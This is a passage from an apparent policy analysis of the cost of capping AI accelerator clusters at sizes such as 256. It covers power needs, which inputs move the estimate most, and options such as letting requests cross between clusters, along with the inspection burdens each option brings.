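A cloud has to secure enough power for peak demand. Epoch AI multiplies the power of GPUs by 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and 1.4 for cooling and losses at peak. The 1.9 kilowatts per accelerator already include the rest of the server, so only the last two factors apply, and each extra accelerator needs 3.0 kilowatts. Operational separation at 256 would therefore need an additional 16 to 39 megawatts.

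The extra accelerators would use less energy than this suggests, because the fleet does no more work than before. Assuming an idle accelerator and its share of the server draw a quarter of their full power, the extra ones would use 28 to 69 gigawatt-hours a year. They would use 11 to 28 gigawatt-hours at a tenth of full power, and 80 to 196 at 71 percent, the average load of a busy data center. Even the highest usage would cost only $16 million a year at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

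### What moves the result most

The next table shows the upper bound for a cap of 256 with operational separation as one input changes at a time. With the middle inputs, the upper bound is 14 percent.

| Input | Favorable case | Unfavorable case |
|---|---|---|
| Job sizes | No gaps: 10% | Largest packing loss: 18% |
| Demand | All clusters surge together by about 10%: 9% | Independent bursts: 19% |
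| Model size | 1 accelerator per copy: 10% | 32 accelerators per copy: 21% |
| Night work | Spread evenly: 10% | In half the clusters: 17% |
| Routing | Requests and jobs may cross: 1% | Neither may cross: 14% |

The result depends most on what routing is permitted, and this effect grows as clusters shrink. Permitted routing changes the upper bound from 23 percent to 1 percent under a cap of 64, and from 72 percent to zero under a cap of 8. Job sizes have little effect on how much extra capacity this fleet needs, because small jobs fill most gaps, but they largely determine how much work the cap forbids.

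How routing must work can matter almost as much as whether routing is allowed. If a network cap of 256 required the router to choose clusters at random, the full headroom loss would return and some night work would no longer fit. The cloud would then need up to 8 percent more accelerators instead of 1 percent.

### Making the cap cheaper

Letting requests cross between clusters, while jobs stay where they are, would cut the upper bound for a cap of 256 from 14 to about 3 percent. A slow link is therefore enough to get most of the benefit of shared scheduling. But inspectors could no longer treat every data link between clusters as suspicious, and would have to measure traffic and look for gradients disguised as requests. Letting jobs cross as well would save about 2 more percentage points, but moving training data and checkpoints takes much faster links, which could also carry much more forbidden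 traffic.

If a government insists on separate clusters, it could still let batch customers open accounts in several of them. Spreading the night work evenly across clusters would cut the upper bound from 14 to 10 percent. Inspectors would then have to check that a customer with programs in 20 clusters was not collecting the programs' results on an outside computer to train one model.

A cap that doesn't match the size of the racks can also waste chips without improving security. Under a cap of 64, the owner of a 72-GPU rack would have to switch off eight GPUs and buy 12.5 percent more to replace them. A cap of 72 avoids this and gives each cluster 12.5 percent more computing power. Similarly, a cap of 288 allows four racks, which can run two 128-GPU jobs, while a cap of 256 allows three racks, which can run only one. Raising the cap to 4,096 would cut the cost of operational separation to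 about 4 percent, but it would allow training jobs 16 times as large as under a cap of 256.

Spares matter mainly under full separation. If several 256-accelerator sites could draw on a shared stock of spares and receive replacements within hours, the upper bound would fall from 19 to about 14 percent. The shared stock would need its own seals and records, because installing a few spare servers next to working ones would make a cluster larger than the cap allows.
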